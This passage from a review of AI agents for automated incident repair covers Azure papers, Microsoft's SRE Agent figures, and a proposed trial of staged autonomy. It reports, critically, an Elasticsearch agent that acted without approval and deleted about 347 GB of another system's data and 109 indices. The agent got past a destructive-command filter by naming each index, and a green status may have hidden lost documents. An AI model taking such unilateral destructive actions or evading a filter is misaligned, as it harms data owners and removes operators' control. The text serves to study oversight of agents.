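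Malik works for Azure Networking, so both papers are an operator's account of its own system. That isn't enough reason to dismiss them, since Narya was also written mostly by Microsoft employees. But Malik's papers give readers much less to check. For Narya, Levy and colleagues published their method of comparison, failed experiments and a correction that reduced their own results.

Staging, narrow limits and the quality of the agent could each explain Malik's results. The gradual expansion limited the agent to familiar categories, and its software checked the blast radius and reversed failed changes. The agent may also have been very good at these repairs. Malik's account suggests that staging also helped persuade the organisation. Even at 94% accuracy, approval for automatic repair required extensive demonstrations and a detailed safety analysis. Malik complains that organisations treat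 human errors as lessons and AI errors as failures of the system.

### Microsoft's figures for Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft has also published figures for Azure SRE Agent, which its own teams use. In March 2026, it reported more than 1,300 agents in use across its services, over 35,000 incidents "mitigated" and more than 20,000 engineering hours saved every month. In April, it again reported 35,000 incidents, this time "handled autonomously" over nine months, and more than 50,000 hours saved. That averages less than 6,000 hours a month, so the two sets of figures are consistent only if most of the saving was very recent or Microsoft counted different things.

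By August, according to Microsoft (2026), the agent was working for more than 3,000 internal services and had processed over 1.5 million incidents. That is about 43 times April's figure. These figures show that the agent is widely used, but processing an incident can mean just summarising it for an engineer. To judge the agent's repairs, readers would also need to know how many it made, how many needed approval and how many failed.

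### An Elasticsearch agent without approval

*Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal — No Human Required* (Mukkolakkal, 2026) describes the opposite approach, using an agent for Elasticsearch, a system for storing and searching large collections of documents. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and had administrator access to the physical servers. It investigated every five minutes, or immediately after a critical alert, and made repairs without asking for approval. A filter blocked certain destructive commands, such as erasing an entire disk.

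The agent completed 300 runs, only about 25 hours of operation at the normal rate. Mukkolakkal calls this a production evaluation, but the installation was labelled as a benchmark, and the paper lists the production system separately. The paper describes two incidents in detail and has no comparison group.

In the first incident, the installation had been unreachable for 18 hours. The agent found that two servers were short of disk space because of old data from Cassandra, an unrelated database. It deleted about 347 GB of that data, and the programs restarted within minutes. It then found 109 indices (collections of documents) that had no valid copy of some of their data. It deleted and recreated them, and the installation's status returned to green.

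An empty new index can have a green status, so the status doesn't show that the documents came back. Mukkolakkal doesn't report whether anyone restored the documents. The loss may not have mattered on a benchmark system, but on a customer's system it could have been worse than the outage. The filter evidently allowed both deletions. It blocked the deletion of indices only if the command didn't name them, and the agent could name each one.

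In the second incident, the agent traced network errors to failing network cards in all three servers. It adjusted Elasticsearch to send less traffic between the servers and recommended replacing the cards. Mukkolakkal doesn't report whether replacing them solved the problem.

In the first incident, an agent that could only restart Elasticsearch would have left the disks full, but the access that made the repair possible also made the deletions possible. The agent probably diagnosed the problem successfully because it could follow it across several systems. However, Mukkolakkal cites the same outage as the reason for giving the agent access to the servers, so the agent may have been designed at least partly in response to the outage it resolved. In acknowledgement mode, an operator could have asked the owner of the Cassandra data whether anyone still needed it, which would have added only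 minutes to an 18-hour outage.

### A trial that could separate the explanations

To find out what staging adds, researchers need to vary it while keeping the agent and its limits the same. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* does something similar for a safety gate. It compares running a language model's repairs directly with first testing each one in a simulated copy of the system. After the simulation, low-risk repairs ran automatically and high-risk ones went to a person. The paper reports that the gate reduced collateral damage from 25.6% to 5.2% and added about 8 seconds to the average recovery. But the experiment doesn't show what a period of shadow operation would add.

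Dai and colleagues argue that choosing a repair and deciding whether it is safe to execute are separate decisions, which most automated methods combine in a single score. A live trial could keep them separate by randomly assigning services to four groups.

| Group | Who or what chooses the repair | When automatic repair begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators, without an agent | Never |
| 2 | Fixed rules | On the first day |
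| 3 | A language-model agent | On the first day |
| 4 | The same agent | After shadow and acknowledgement modes |

Groups 2, 3 and 4 would have the same narrow limits. Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the value of fast automatic repair without much intelligence. Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show what a more capable agent adds, and comparing groups 3 and 4 would show the effect of staging.

Letting an agent act without approval from the first day is defensible only for actions such as restarting one stateless instance, where approval is rarely worth the delay. Removing the limits on a live service would be reckless, so researchers would have to study their effect another way. The gate could log every proposal the limits block, and researchers could run those proposals in a sandbox to see how many would have caused harm.

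Researchers should assign whole services to each group rather than single incidents, because one repair can affect a service's next incident. They should define the eligible incidents in advance and count all of them, including those the agent declines. They should measure time from the first alert in every group. They should also count harmful repairs by operators, because otherwise they can't tell whether the agent is more dangerous than the people it replaces.

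The trial needs to compare groups 3 and 4 on total outage time from the first day, including group 4's shadow period, and on the rate of harmful repairs after both groups have reached automatic mode. Staging might lower that rate but still cause more outage time than it prevents.

Staging can also improve the agent, because engineers fix the mistakes they find in the shadow log. If they shared those fixes with group 3, the difference between the groups would shrink and staging would look less useful than it is. Each group therefore needs its own copy of the agent. At the end, researchers could test both copies on the same sandbox faults. If group 4's copy did better, that would show staging had improved the agent. If the copies did equally well but group 4 had still caused less harm, it would more likely be because engineers had promoted only the safer action classes.

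Such a trial would have to be large. Each group would need about 550 independent repairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a harm rate of 8% from one of 4%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. But repairs on the same service aren't fully independent. With 60 repairs per service and a correlation of 0.05 between them, each group would need about 2,200 repairs from 36 services, for a total of roughly 145 services across all groups. Distinguishing 2% from 1% would take about 600 services. Microsoft could run either trial across the 3,000 services that already use its agent, but most companies would have to pool their results with others.
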